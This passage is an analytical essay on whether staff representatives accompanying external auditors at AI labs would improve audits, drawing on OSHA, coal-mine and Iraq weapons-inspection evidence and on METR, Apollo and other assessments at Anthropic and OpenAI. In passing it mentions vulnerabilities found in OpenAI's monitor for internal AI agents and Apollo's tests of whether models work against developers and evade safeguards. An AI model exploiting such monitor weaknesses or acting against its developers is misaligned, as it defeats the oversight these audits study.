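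Briefings matter most because that is where management gives its account. An agreement modelled on section 8(e) would leave them out, so an AI lab would need to add them explicitly. Otherwise, the representative could miss most of what accompaniment is meant to let them see and hear.

A representative could also help auditors search logs. UNMOVIC's computer specialists searched Iraqi machines for key words and phrases, and found some useful information about purchases for the missile programme. The method depended heavily on choosing the right words and having enough translators. AI labs have their own vocabulary too. If a team calls its unmonitored cluster "the annex", an auditor who searches for "monitoring disabled" may find nothing, but a representative who knows the nickname can tell the auditor to search for it.

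Training records have a different weakness because people write some of them before the run they describe. Iraq gave UN inspectors forged documents, but also drafts and private notes that the inspectors had to learn to recognize as such. A lab can mislead an auditor without forging anything. Its plan for a training run may be sincere but out of date because an engineer changed the settings when the run was failing. Someone who worked on the run could point the auditor to the later record.

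The choice of samples may matter most. In one planned assessment at OpenAI, METR will sample saved versions of a model, transcripts and monitoring records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to Mowshowitz. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, and a large run produces far more attempts than anyone can read. UNMOVIC warned that sampling at only a few points can be counterproductive, because people may take a negative result as proof that nothing is there. Its predecessor found traces of breakdown products of the nerve agent VX on process equipment only in 1997, after identifying the plant Iraq had used. UNMOVIC recommended asking a machine's manufacturer where best to sample, and the equivalent at an AI lab is asking the staff who built the system.

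A representative could also bias the audit by steering the auditor towards a rival team or away from their own. The auditor can guard against this by choosing part of the sample at random and using the representative's suggestions for the rest.

One representative also could not attend everything. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. A representative who shadowed all six would have no time for their own job and would learn which colleagues had met with the auditors. It would make more sense for the representative to attend the briefings, help plan the searches and samples, and leave the auditors alone in between.

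### What a good lead is worth

Much depends on whom the auditor talks to. In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 staff, 20 know about a gap in its monitoring, and the auditor has time for 15 interviews.

If the auditor draws names at random, the chance that the first person knows nothing about the gap is 980/1,000. For the second it is 979/999, and so on down to 966/986 for the fifteenth. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance of missing all 20:

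980/1,000 × 979/999 × … × 966/986 ≈ 0.74

The auditor therefore has about a 26% chance of interviewing at least one person who knows. But people may keep quiet. If each person who knows has only a 30% chance of mentioning the gap, a random interview has a 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 chance of revealing it. The chance of hearing about it in 15 interviews is roughly:

1 − (1 − 0.006)^15 ≈ 0.09

Now suppose a staff representative directs the auditor to a team of 60 that includes all 20 people who know. One in three members of the team knows, so each interview has a 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.1 chance of revealing the gap:

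1 − (1 − 0.1)^15 ≈ 0.8

The chance rises from about 9% to about 80%, even though staff are no more willing to speak. The auditor would need roughly 250 interviews with people picked at random to do as well. Even if a wrong tip wasted all 15 interviews, following the representative would beat picking at random as long as the tip was right more than about one time in nine.

The comparison with random names overstates the representative's advantage, however. A competent auditor interested in monitoring would start with the people who run it. If the organisation chart leads to the same team of 60, the representative has added nothing. The representative improves on the chart only when the people with the relevant knowledge are somewhere unexpected, such as a research group with its own computers.

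The 80% also assumes that each person decides independently whether to speak, but fear often spreads through a whole team. If there is a 30% chance that everyone on the team will talk and a 70% chance that nobody will, the auditor's chance of hearing about the gap falls to about 30%, even with a good lead. The representative could also make people less candid by sitting in. If that cut each person's chance of speaking from 30% to 10%, the 80% would fall to about 40%. So the representative should usually point out the team and then leave.

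If the auditor can interview only people on a company list, and the list leaves out all 20, the chance is zero. Neither more interviews nor better protection for those who speak will help. The company may have left them out innocently, by listing senior people who seemed useful. This is a practical concern because OpenAI uses approved-contact lists, which name the employees with whom an assessor may hold substantive talks without first telling the company.

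Iraq's lists of weapons personnel show how much such lists can vary in completeness. Blix reported that Iraq first named about 400 people from its chemical, biological and missile programmes, when UN inspectors already knew of more than 3,500 from earlier interviews and documents. Iraq later added about 80. But its list of 430 nuclear staff covered the great majority of the essential people, according to an IAEA report quoted by the Iraq Inquiry. The inspectors could judge the lists because they had years of records to compare them with. An auditor new to an AI lab has no such records, but a staff representative could notice who was missing from the lab's list.

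## Whether worker participation makes inspections better

Most evidence on whether inspectors learn more when workers accompany them comes from US workplace inspections. Researchers have usually compared unionized workplaces with non-union ones, because union workers are much more likely to use their right to accompany the inspector. These studies therefore measure the combined effect of everything a union does, and accompanying the inspector is a small part of that.

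### Three effects that are easy to confuse

A union can bring more inspections to a workplace, help the inspector find more on each visit, or reduce injuries. One of these can happen without the others, and the number of violations that inspectors cite is a poor guide to which it was. Roughly:

violations cited per year = inspections per year × hazards present × share of hazards found

Suppose a factory has ten hazards, OSHA inspects it every other year, and the inspector finds 40% of them. OSHA then records an average of 0.5 × 10 × 0.4 = 2 violations a year. The workers then form a union, which gets OSHA to come every year and persuades management to fix half the hazards. OSHA still records 1 × 5 × 0.4 = 2 violations a year, although the factory is much safer. If a worker representative also helps the inspector find 60% of the hazards, the number rises to 3, and the factory looks worse than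 it did before the union formed.

Having workers accompany inspectors should mainly raise the share of hazards the inspectors find. None of the studies measures that share, because nobody knows how many hazards the inspectors missed. Injury rates are a less direct measure, because they fall only if the employer fixes what the inspector found and those hazards were the ones hurting people.

### Who uses the right

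In *Enforcing OSHA*, David Weil (1991) compared union and non-union factories using OSHA's enforcement records and business-census data on US manufacturing in 1985. According to Sojourner and Yang, in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, he found large differences in how likely OSHA was to inspect, how likely a workers' representative was to take part, and the level of violations and penalties. Weil's later summary, in *Individual Rights and Collective Agents* (2004), adds that inspections of union workplaces lasted longer and that employers there had less time to fix what inspectors found.

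This is good evidence that union workers use their rights more, but weaker evidence that the union caused the stricter enforcement. Workers in dangerous factories may be more likely to unionize, and OSHA may be more likely to inspect and fine those factories anyway. The evidence also covers only one industry in one year.

Weil convincingly explains why workers rarely use such rights alone. The worker who comes forward has to learn the rules and risk the employer's anger, while everyone on the shop floor shares the benefit. For example, suppose better ventilation is worth $100 to each of 50 workers, but a worker would need $1,000 to make up for the effort and risk of speaking up. The group would gain $5,000, but no individual would gain enough to justify acting. A union can weigh the benefit to all 50. It also reduces the effort and risk, because it already knows the rules and can defend a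 member whom the employer tries to dismiss. Weil also cites a government survey in which many OSHA inspectors blamed limited participation on workers' ignorance of their rights and lack of protection from reprisal.

An AI researcher who contradicts a manager in front of an auditor is in a similar position, but most of the people who would benefit don't work at the lab.

### Close union elections

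Sojourner and Yang tried to separate the effect of the union from the effect of workplace danger. They used a regression-discontinuity design, comparing workplaces where just over half the votes favored union representation with workplaces where just under half did. A workplace where the union got 52% should be much like one where it got 48%, but only the first gets a certified union, which has the legal right to bargain for the workers.

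The sample contained 31,052 private workplaces that held such an election between 1985 and 2009, with at least 20 votes cast and no sign of an earlier union. Sojourner and Yang matched them to OSHA's records up to 2011 and adjusted for each workplace's industry and its history before the vote.

Union certification led to about 7 more inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces, compared with an average of 30 in the sample. It also made union representatives much more likely to be present at inspections. The raw increase was 7 percentage points, but this counts the 74% of workplaces with no OSHA record as having no representative. Adjusting for that gives an increase of about 27 points among workplaces that OSHA inspected.

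Inspectors also cited about 2.2 more violations a year per 100 workplaces, and penalties rose by an average of $139 per workplace per year, though the evidence for the increase in penalties was weaker. Some of both increases occurred because OSHA inspected more often. The share of inspections that found any violation barely changed (an estimated 0.04%, with a standard error of 0.85%). When Sojourner and Yang adjusted for the number of inspections, the effect on their index of violations fell from 7.9% to 5.0% of a standard deviation. If certification had no effect, a result that large would occur by chance about one time in thirteen.

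A union may help inspectors find more, or more serious, violations where they would have found something anyway, but it doesn't seem to make them more likely to find a violation in the first place. That would make sense if representatives are better at showing an inspector how far a problem extends than at revealing that one exists. In an AI audit, a representative could tell an auditor who has found one unmonitored cluster about three others.

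The study found no fall in injuries, but its injury data were poor. OSHA's records contained only about a quarter to a third of the workplace deaths in the national census. Unions may also make workers more likely to report injuries, which would hide a real improvement. Sojourner and Yang note that a similar study with better accident data also found no effect on accident rates. They also note that the effect of OSHA inspections on manufacturing injuries had disappeared by 1998. If inspections did little for safety, worker representatives could not have reduced injuries much by improving them.

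There are two other reasons for caution. First, suspiciously many elections ended on one side of the 50% line, which suggests that unions or employers sometimes changed the outcome of very close votes, but excluding the closest elections gave similar results. Second, the increase in enforcement came almost entirely from workplaces where the union won with between 50% and 55% of the vote, not those where it won easily. The authors doubt this is a fluke, but it makes the finding hard to apply to unions in general.

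### Coal mines

Coal mines have better injury data, and miners' representatives have stronger rights during inspections. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, studied 2,635 underground mines between 1993 and 2010, of which 355 had a union for at least part of that time. She adjusted for factors such as mine size, age, productivity and past penalties.

Union mines had between 14% and 32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and amputations, and between 29% and 83% fewer deaths than non-union mines. But they reported about 15% more injuries overall and about 35% more non-traumatic injuries. Morantz attributes this to differences in what mines report. A death is very hard to hide, but a sore back goes on record only if the miner mentions it and someone writes it down.

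An AI lab could run into the same problem. If it gave staff a role in audits and recorded incidents went up, outsiders might conclude that the lab had become less safe, even if its staff had only become more willing to report them.

The range for deaths is wide because there were only 353 of them, 75 at union mines. Morantz also couldn't observe the ages, experience or pay of the miners at each mine, any of which could affect safety. Ideally, she would have followed mines as they gained or lost a union, but only 164 mines with usable data did so. Among them, the fall in traumatic injuries was small enough to be due to chance, although the fall in deaths was still large. She gives these mines little weight because about half of them went through another upheaval around the same time, such as a new owner or a collapse in production.

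Studies of the 1970s and 1980s found no such benefit from unions, and in Morantz's data the gap in traumatic injuries was small until the late 1990s. She finds it most promising to explain this by the time the miners' union needed to train people who could use their rights well. "It can take a generation to institutionalize a robust safety culture," a union official told her. I expect AI lab staff to learn faster, but a researcher probably won't be much use at their first audit.

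Besides accompanying inspectors, a miners' safety committee carries out its own inspections, trains miners, follows appeals and, under one major union contract, can shut down a dangerous part of the mine. Any of these activities could have saved lives even if inspectors found no additional hazards.

Morantz (2011), in *Does Unionization Strengthen Regulatory Enforcement?*, used records from 1995 to 2009 and found that inspectors spent more time at union mines, but mainly at small ones. In her main model, the union adds about 24 hours of regular inspection per quarter at the smallest mines, and this falls by about 21 hours for every 100 full-time workers. The extra time therefore disappears at around 115 workers, and the average union mine had 184. If longer inspections were what made union mines safer, the reduction in serious injuries should have been greatest at small mines, but it was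 greatest at large ones.

Inspectors also cited about as many violations per quarter at union mines as at other mines. Since they spent longer at small union mines, most of Morantz's models show fewer violations per hour of inspection. This could mean that union mines had fewer hazards to find, that inspectors spent the extra hours on harder problems, or that having a representative there slowed them down. Her data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

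Union mines did pay higher fines, but that is limited evidence of worker representatives' influence, because either of two parts of the mine inspectorate's formula could raise the fine even if a representative said nothing. The formula puts mines into uneven size bands and charges bigger mines more, and union mines tend to be bigger. It also counts how many people a hazard could hurt, and that number might be higher at a union mine if its contract requires larger crews.

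### Is it the union or the representative?

Even a perfect study of unions would not isolate the effect of accompaniment, because unions may influence inspections even when no representative accompanies the inspector. A union may teach workers to recognise hazards, make them less afraid to answer questions in private, and send someone to the meetings before and after the inspection. Inspectors may also be more careful when they know a union will read the citation.

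Sojourner and Yang came closest to testing this when they compared types of inspection. OSHA makes some inspections because someone complained. A union can easily prompt these, so a rise in the violations they find may only reflect better-chosen complaints. OSHA schedules other inspections centrally, without regard to whether a workplace has a union, so better-chosen complaints can't explain a rise there.

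| Effect of certifying a union | Scheduled inspections | Inspections after complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces | No clear change (−0.3) | +7.4 |
| Share with a union representative, before adjusting for uninspected workplaces | +3.0 points | +6.4 points |
| Violations, in standard deviations | +4.4%, could easily be chance | +8.6%, weak evidence |
| Penalties, in standard deviations | +9.5%, weak evidence | +6.6%, stronger evidence |

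Union representatives attended more of the scheduled inspections, and penalties rose a little, as one would expect if accompaniment helped. But the estimate for violations is imprecise, ranging from a fall of about 4% of a standard deviation to a rise of about 12%. The union could also have made workers more talkative once the inspector was there, even though it didn't bring the inspector in. Sojourner and Yang themselves call this "weak evidence".

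Safety committees are another way to give workers a role without relying entirely on a union. Weil (1999), in *Are Mandated Health and Safety Committees Substitutes for or Supplements to Labor Unions?*, compared inspection records from the two years before and after Oregon made such committees compulsory in 1991. Enforcement strengthened considerably in union workplaces but only slightly elsewhere. This doesn't isolate the effect of accompaniment either, since committees do many things. But it suggests that a formal right achieves little when workers have no organisation to help them use it. If a lab announced a right to accompany auditors and did nothing more, its staff might never use it.

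No published study appears to isolate the effect of having a worker representative accompany the inspector. OSHA could test this by choosing non-union workplaces at random, giving their workers extra help in picking a representative, and comparing what inspectors find there with what they find at the other non-union workplaces. It can't refuse representatives to a random half of workplaces, because the law entitles workers to have one.

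This would take a lot of inspections. Suppose inspectors find a serious violation at 50% of workplaces without a representative and 60% with one. If the extra help makes accompaniment 30 percentage points more common, the difference between inspections with and without that help is 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, OSHA would need about 4,350 inspections in each group. It carries out enough inspections to do this within a year or two.

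AI labs will not have thousands of audits to compare, so an auditor could record where each important finding came from and whether they already had the evidence when the representative spoke. That wouldn't prove what the auditor would have found alone, but it would be more useful than asking everyone afterwards whether the representative helped.

### Private factory audits

Many clothing brands and other companies pay private auditors to check conditions at their suppliers' factories. These audits resemble AI audits more closely than OSHA inspections do, because the auditor usually has no legal power to enter and may want to be hired again.

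Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed thousands of these audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, when they had less experience or training, when the whole team was male, and when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer. Nobody assigned auditors to factories at random, so differences between the factories may explain some of these results, though it seems unlikely that paying for its own audit makes a factory safer.

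The study did not test whether workers' participation helps, but it suggests a benefit that is mostly missing from the research on unions. An auditor may notice a problem and leave it out of the report, perhaps because they have come to like the managers. A representative who was there would know what the auditor had seen and could ask why the problem was left out. The finding about repeat visits also somewhat supports the worry that embedded assessors will become too friendly with a lab's staff.

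Clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh in 2013, after the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Independent engineers inspected the factories, workers' representatives could take part, and the Accord published the results. Brands had to stop buying from suppliers that refused to make repairs.

Factories made many repairs under the Accord, but it is impossible to tell how much workers' participation contributed. Many factories would have installed fire doors anyway to avoid losing a major customer, and an engineer can spot an overloaded column without a worker's help. Workers' knowledge should matter more for problems that management can hide during an inspection, such as an exit that is locked the rest of the year. AI audits involve both kinds of problem. An auditor can check whether a monitoring system exists,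 but may need staff to tell them that it was off last month.

### The employers' case

Employers object that worker participation distracts inspectors, and that workers and unions use it to pursue other disputes. OSHA's rules require inspectors to avoid unreasonable disruption to the business. OSHA considers participation "critically important" to getting the necessary information about hazards, but the studies can support much less confidence than that.

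There is little evidence that worker representatives distract inspectors. The lower number of violations found per hour at union mines could reflect distraction, but it could equally mean that those mines are safer. Sojourner and Yang's results count against serious distraction, since inspectors of newly unionised workplaces were no less likely to find a violation. Even a modest loss of time could still matter in an AI audit that lasts only six weeks. If a representative argued at every briefing, the auditor might make better use of the time by reading logs.

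The evidence that safety rights get mixed up with other disputes is stronger. A 1979 article on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that many employers feared this because workers and unions could request an inspection at will. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, later found that between 1994 and 1998 OSHA carried out about 1,900 inspections a year at workplaces with labour unrest. About 68% of these followed a complaint, a death or a catastrophe, compared with about 27% of all OSHA inspections.

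Some of those complaints were probably meant to pressure management. Weil, who is sympathetic to unions, accepts that they may have reasons to use safety rights as leverage in bargaining or strikes. Sojourner and Yang suggest that unions with a bare majority may find OSHA complaints especially attractive, which would explain why enforcement rose mainly after close elections. However, dangerous conditions can also cause unrest, and negotiating tactics would not explain deaths and catastrophes. GAO's explanation was that OSHA has to investigate valid complaints, whatever their motive.

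Much of the opposition to the 2024 rule stems from a related worry about union organising. According to ISHN, a trade magazine for safety professionals, some of the workers who asked OSHA about outside representatives before 2013 were interested in forming a union. Their safety concerns could still be valid, just as a union seeking new members can be right that a machine is missing a guard.

Most of this evidence concerns who requests an inspection, and a right to accompany an auditor wouldn't let lab staff start an audit. Their representative could still have another agenda, such as getting the lab to drop a military contract. If the representative reports a gap in monitoring, the auditor should check the claim the same way whatever the motive, and leave the contract out of the report unless it falls within the audit's scope.

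## What auditors at AI labs learn from staff now

There is much less evidence from AI labs than from factories and mines. No lab appears to have let its staff choose someone to accompany an auditor, so the closest evidence is what auditors have learned from staff without such a companion. Anthropic and OpenAI both brought auditors inside in the second half of 2026, on quite different terms.

### From pledges to pilots

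After Amodei pledged employee-like access at Anthropic in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise on 12 September. Six days later, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would be one of its evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch models during training, follow the decisions behind them and "speak directly to employees". The company added that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see.

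OpenAI published its own expectations on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that they list four areas to examine and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much weaker than Altman's, since a lab could arguably keep it by paying a firm to test finished models without ever letting the firm speak to an engineer.

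On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot involving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He took the omission as a sign that the company was backing away from the pledge, but still welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything. By 4 December, Apollo Research was complaining publicly that OpenAI had made its part too narrow.

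### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment at Anthropic is the only one of these projects to have produced a full public report. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR also saw the results of employee surveys.

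Interviews can't have taken up much of this work. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks put in about 138 working days. Even if each of the 15 interviews took one person a full day, including preparation and notes, together they would have used only about 11% of that time.

Whether METR's 15 interviews with Anthropic staff were enough depends on who was interviewed. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Lorica explains who picked them. METR could look for people who disagreed with management if it chose from the whole company, but if Anthropic suggested the names, METR may have met the people who were best at explaining the company's view. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but the access still went further than METR had expected.

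The assessment is not a fair test of employee-like access, because METR started in August, before Anthropic made its pledge. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems, and it did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models.

It was still a big improvement on what METR could do in June, when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 shortly before release. METR (2026) ran the model remotely on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a little extra information from the company. The tasks were too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

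### What came from staff and what came from data

Redactions hide much of the evidence METR found most informative, so nobody outside can trace each conclusion to its source. The published accounts allow a rough division:

| METR's conclusion | What it seems to rest on |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | Mostly benchmark scores, plus evidence that Anthropic redacted |
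| Faster growth in training compute is not the reason | Company data |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | METR's judgment, using both data and staff accounts |
| AI can't yet make major contributions to model training on its own, but may soon | Partly what researchers described |

METR needed little help from staff to reach its first conclusion. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, and estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. More interviews wouldn't have narrowed that range much, because the uncertainty comes from the benchmarks and the statistics.

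Staff were more useful in explaining why progress had sped up. One researcher said that setting up a single experiment used to take a day or two, so colleagues left some ideas untested. With AI, the researcher said, they now tried far more of them. A benchmark score couldn't have revealed this. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

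METR also looked at informal polls in which staff voted with emoji on Slack, the company's internal messaging system. In October, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR reasonably treated this as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company for relying on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

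Staff can feel 12 times faster while the company makes progress only twice as fast. Suppose that 55% of the time needed to improve a model goes on work that AI speeds up 12 times, and the other 45% goes on waiting for training runs and other things that AI doesn't speed up. The whole job then takes this fraction of the time it used to:

0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5

Progress is therefore about twice as fast. But if AI speeds up only 20% of the job, the work takes 0.8 + 0.2/12 ≈ 0.82 of the original time, and progress is only about 1.2 times as fast. An auditor can't tell from the poll which estimate is closer. Someone who knows where projects get stuck could help, although most researchers know this only about their own projects.

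This suggests a limit on what a staff representative could add. Staff are good witnesses to particular facts, such as whether anyone skipped a test or what happened when a run failed, but they are much less reliable on what caused a change across the whole company. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain too. A representative who told METR at every briefing that hiring explained everything would have left it worse off than it was with 15 people who disagreed.

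### What documents revealed

One striking finding came from a document, a private version of Anthropic's August risk report that METR read. The public version described a significant speed-up in Anthropic's research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

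The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

METR had both the public and private versions, and comparing them was more reliable than anyone's memory. A staff representative could have warned an auditor who had only the public version that the private one was less certain.

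Auditors can also find gaps by attacking a system. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities in it. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems, though METR has not verified this. An engineer on the monitoring team may already have known about some of these weaknesses, but an auditor who can find them independently doesn't need the engineer to disclose them.

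Some information is obvious to staff but hidden from everyone else. Brinsa points out that one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment was the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. Any of those employees could have told METR roughly when they started using it. An outsider who watches only public releases would never learn the date if Anthropic didn't release the model.

METR also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Safety researchers at the company presumably know whether they wait longer for computers than their colleagues do, so a few of them could have given METR a partial answer. But a representative would have had no right to restore a subject that Anthropic had removed from the audit.

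### Who may talk to whom at OpenAI

Access to OpenAI staff varies by assessor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes common protocols for the pilot, including one for discussions with employees. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says it offers these discussions according to what each assessment needs.

Apollo Research has the clearest terms. Its team will examine four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to work against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that it would be possible to detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to "researchers who can provide context", along with models, training data and monitoring records.

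Apollo can talk freely only to the people on its approved-contact list. NPR reports that the assessors have to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else at OpenAI who approaches them. Apollo's right to publish what employees tell it is also limited.

In its planned assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, METR would set its own priorities and decide how to search the records, within the agreed limits. OpenAI's description of what METR may sample doesn't mention interviews. METR could therefore have considerable freedom to search the data but much less to ask staff what it means.

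Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review a selection of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Its detailed public list of what its staff may see doesn't include interviews, but they will work in OpenAI's offices, so they will presumably talk to some of its staff. They can ask for more access during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

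Goodfire's researchers will probably work most closely with OpenAI's staff, because they will help monitor and debug training runs. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If so, Goodfire may hear a great deal from staff, but the public will learn only what Goodfire publishes during the work.

Sydney Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors really seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also complained that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack. The lack of Slack access may be the more serious limit, because messages there would show assessors which employees were worried about what before they interviewed anyone. For example, if three engineers had spent a week arguing on Slack about whether to switch off a noisy monitor, an assessor could search for the monitor's name, find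 the argument and know whom to interview. Without Slack, the assessor has to ask the right person the right question, and that person has to remember the argument.

OpenAI has good reason to be somewhat cautious about giving assessors access to internal messages. At a large company, these contain medical details, complaints about colleagues, customer secrets and many half-serious remarks that look terrible out of context. An assessor could use only certain channels or ask an employee to run the searches, but none of the four assessors appears to have such an arrangement.

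In reply to the criticism, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

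The right to ask for more contacts helps only an assessor who already knows a name, and an assessor might not know, for example, that an unlisted engineer on another team once turned the monitoring off. OpenAI would also learn from each request what the assessor was interested in, and the engineer's manager might hear about the question before the engineer did.

### Apollo's complaint

By early December, the argument was mainly about what Apollo could examine. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might not be able to tell whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale, Von Arx's group, agreed that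 Apollo might not reach a definitive result.

EconoTimes reports OpenAI's description of the pilot, which includes models, training records, monitoring information, help from staff and computing resources, but doesn't quote a direct reply from the company. Both accounts could be true, because an assessor can have all of these for one stage of training and none for the next.

The complaint also doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its agreement. Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, but accepted them. The two sides may have read "training" differently when they signed, or OpenAI may have tightened its interpretation later.

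Either way, a staff representative could not have settled the dispute, because the right to accompany an auditor does not include the right to decide where the auditor may go. Apollo can only rely on its contract or complain in public.

A representative could make that right to complain more useful. Suppose OpenAI lets Apollo examine one stage of training, but the representative knows that the odd behaviour started in a later stage and tells Apollo to request those records. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report exactly which records it was denied, and readers learn much more from this than from a general remark about limited access. Transluce already plans to publish what it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. But an assessor can only request things it knows about, and confidentiality rules might prevent the representative from describing the later stage, even to Apollo.

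### An approved contact or a representative

Under a right to accompany, staff would choose the person, and nobody would need permission to speak to someone who was already in the room:

| | Apollo's approved-contact list | Employee-like access, as Anthropic describes it | Right to accompany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the employee? | OpenAI approves the list, and Apollo can ask for more names | Probably the auditor, though Anthropic may decline requests | The staff |
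| Who can start a conversation? | Apollo, with people on the list; others can approach Apollo, but the conversation has to wait | The auditor or the employee | The auditor or the representative, and colleagues can go to the representative |
| Who is told? | OpenAI, before any substantive talk with someone not on the list | No general duty to tell the company is known | Management knows who the representative is, but need not know who gave them a tip |

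The biggest difference concerns employees who want to approach the auditor themselves. Imagine that 20 people at a lab know about a gap in its monitoring, and that each has a 5% chance of raising it with an auditor if they can do so quietly. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.64

If the auditor has to tell the company first, some of these people will decide not to bother. Suppose the rule cuts each person's chance from 5% to 1%. The chance that the auditor hears from anyone then falls to:

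1 − (1 − 0.01)^20 ≈ 0.18

Nobody has measured either percentage, and the real effect could be much smaller, particularly at a lab where people already argue openly with their managers. But even if each person is only slightly reluctant to speak, the auditor can lose most of its unprompted tips.

A representative could recover some of them. An engineer could mention the gap informally to the representative, who could raise it with the auditor without naming the engineer. The company would know that the representative had spoken, but it expected that anyway. The auditor would get the tip second-hand and would need to confirm it with a log or a configuration file. Someone would also have to check that the lab's contact rules allowed the representative to pass on such tips, since a strict reading could treat this as a way of getting round the list.

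### When auditors already have employee-like access

A staff representative adds fairly little if an auditor can talk to any employee, read internal messages and attend ordinary meetings. The auditor can then find its own leads and check a manager's claim by asking other staff. METR's experience at Anthropic offers limited support for this. METR obtained candid and conflicting views from staff in about 15 interviews without a representative, and its hardest problems were noisy benchmarks and redactions.

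A representative might still save an auditor time at the start by explaining which team's figures other teams distrust, or which documents staff have stopped updating. An auditor who stays for a year will learn these things anyway, but one who stays for eleven weeks may not learn them until week nine.

Formal briefings are the other exception, because a representative who heard a manager's presentation could tell a busy auditor which statements to check. This could justify a few hours of a representative's time each month, but not having someone accompany the auditors every day.

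A representative could also do harm where staff can already speak to the auditor directly, because the lab might start to treat the representative as the proper channel and discourage everyone else from contacting the auditor. To avoid this, the terms should state that the representative adds to direct contact and does not replace it.

"Employee-like access" covers both systems and people, and a lab could be generous with one and strict with the other. An auditor who has a company laptop but needs a manager's approval for every interview is closer to OpenAI's pilot than the term would lead readers to expect.

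### When auditors don't have it

Having staff accompany assessors would help more under OpenAI's terms, but the benefit would differ among the four assessors. Transluce will review only some of OpenAI's internal tests, so someone who helped build the full set could tell it which tests are missing and whether the company recently dropped any. METR could ask why the monitoring records from its chosen run change halfway through. Apollo could learn what to request from outside its narrow scope. Goodfire would probably gain the least, because its researchers will already be working with OpenAI's.

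Even so, there are more obvious remedies than accompaniment. OpenAI could let assessors speak to any employee without telling the company, and give them a searchable copy of the relevant Slack channels. Either change would be simpler than electing a staff representative, and together they would probably reveal more than a single representative could. If auditors can have only one, they should choose an unrestricted right to talk to staff over a right for staff to accompany them.

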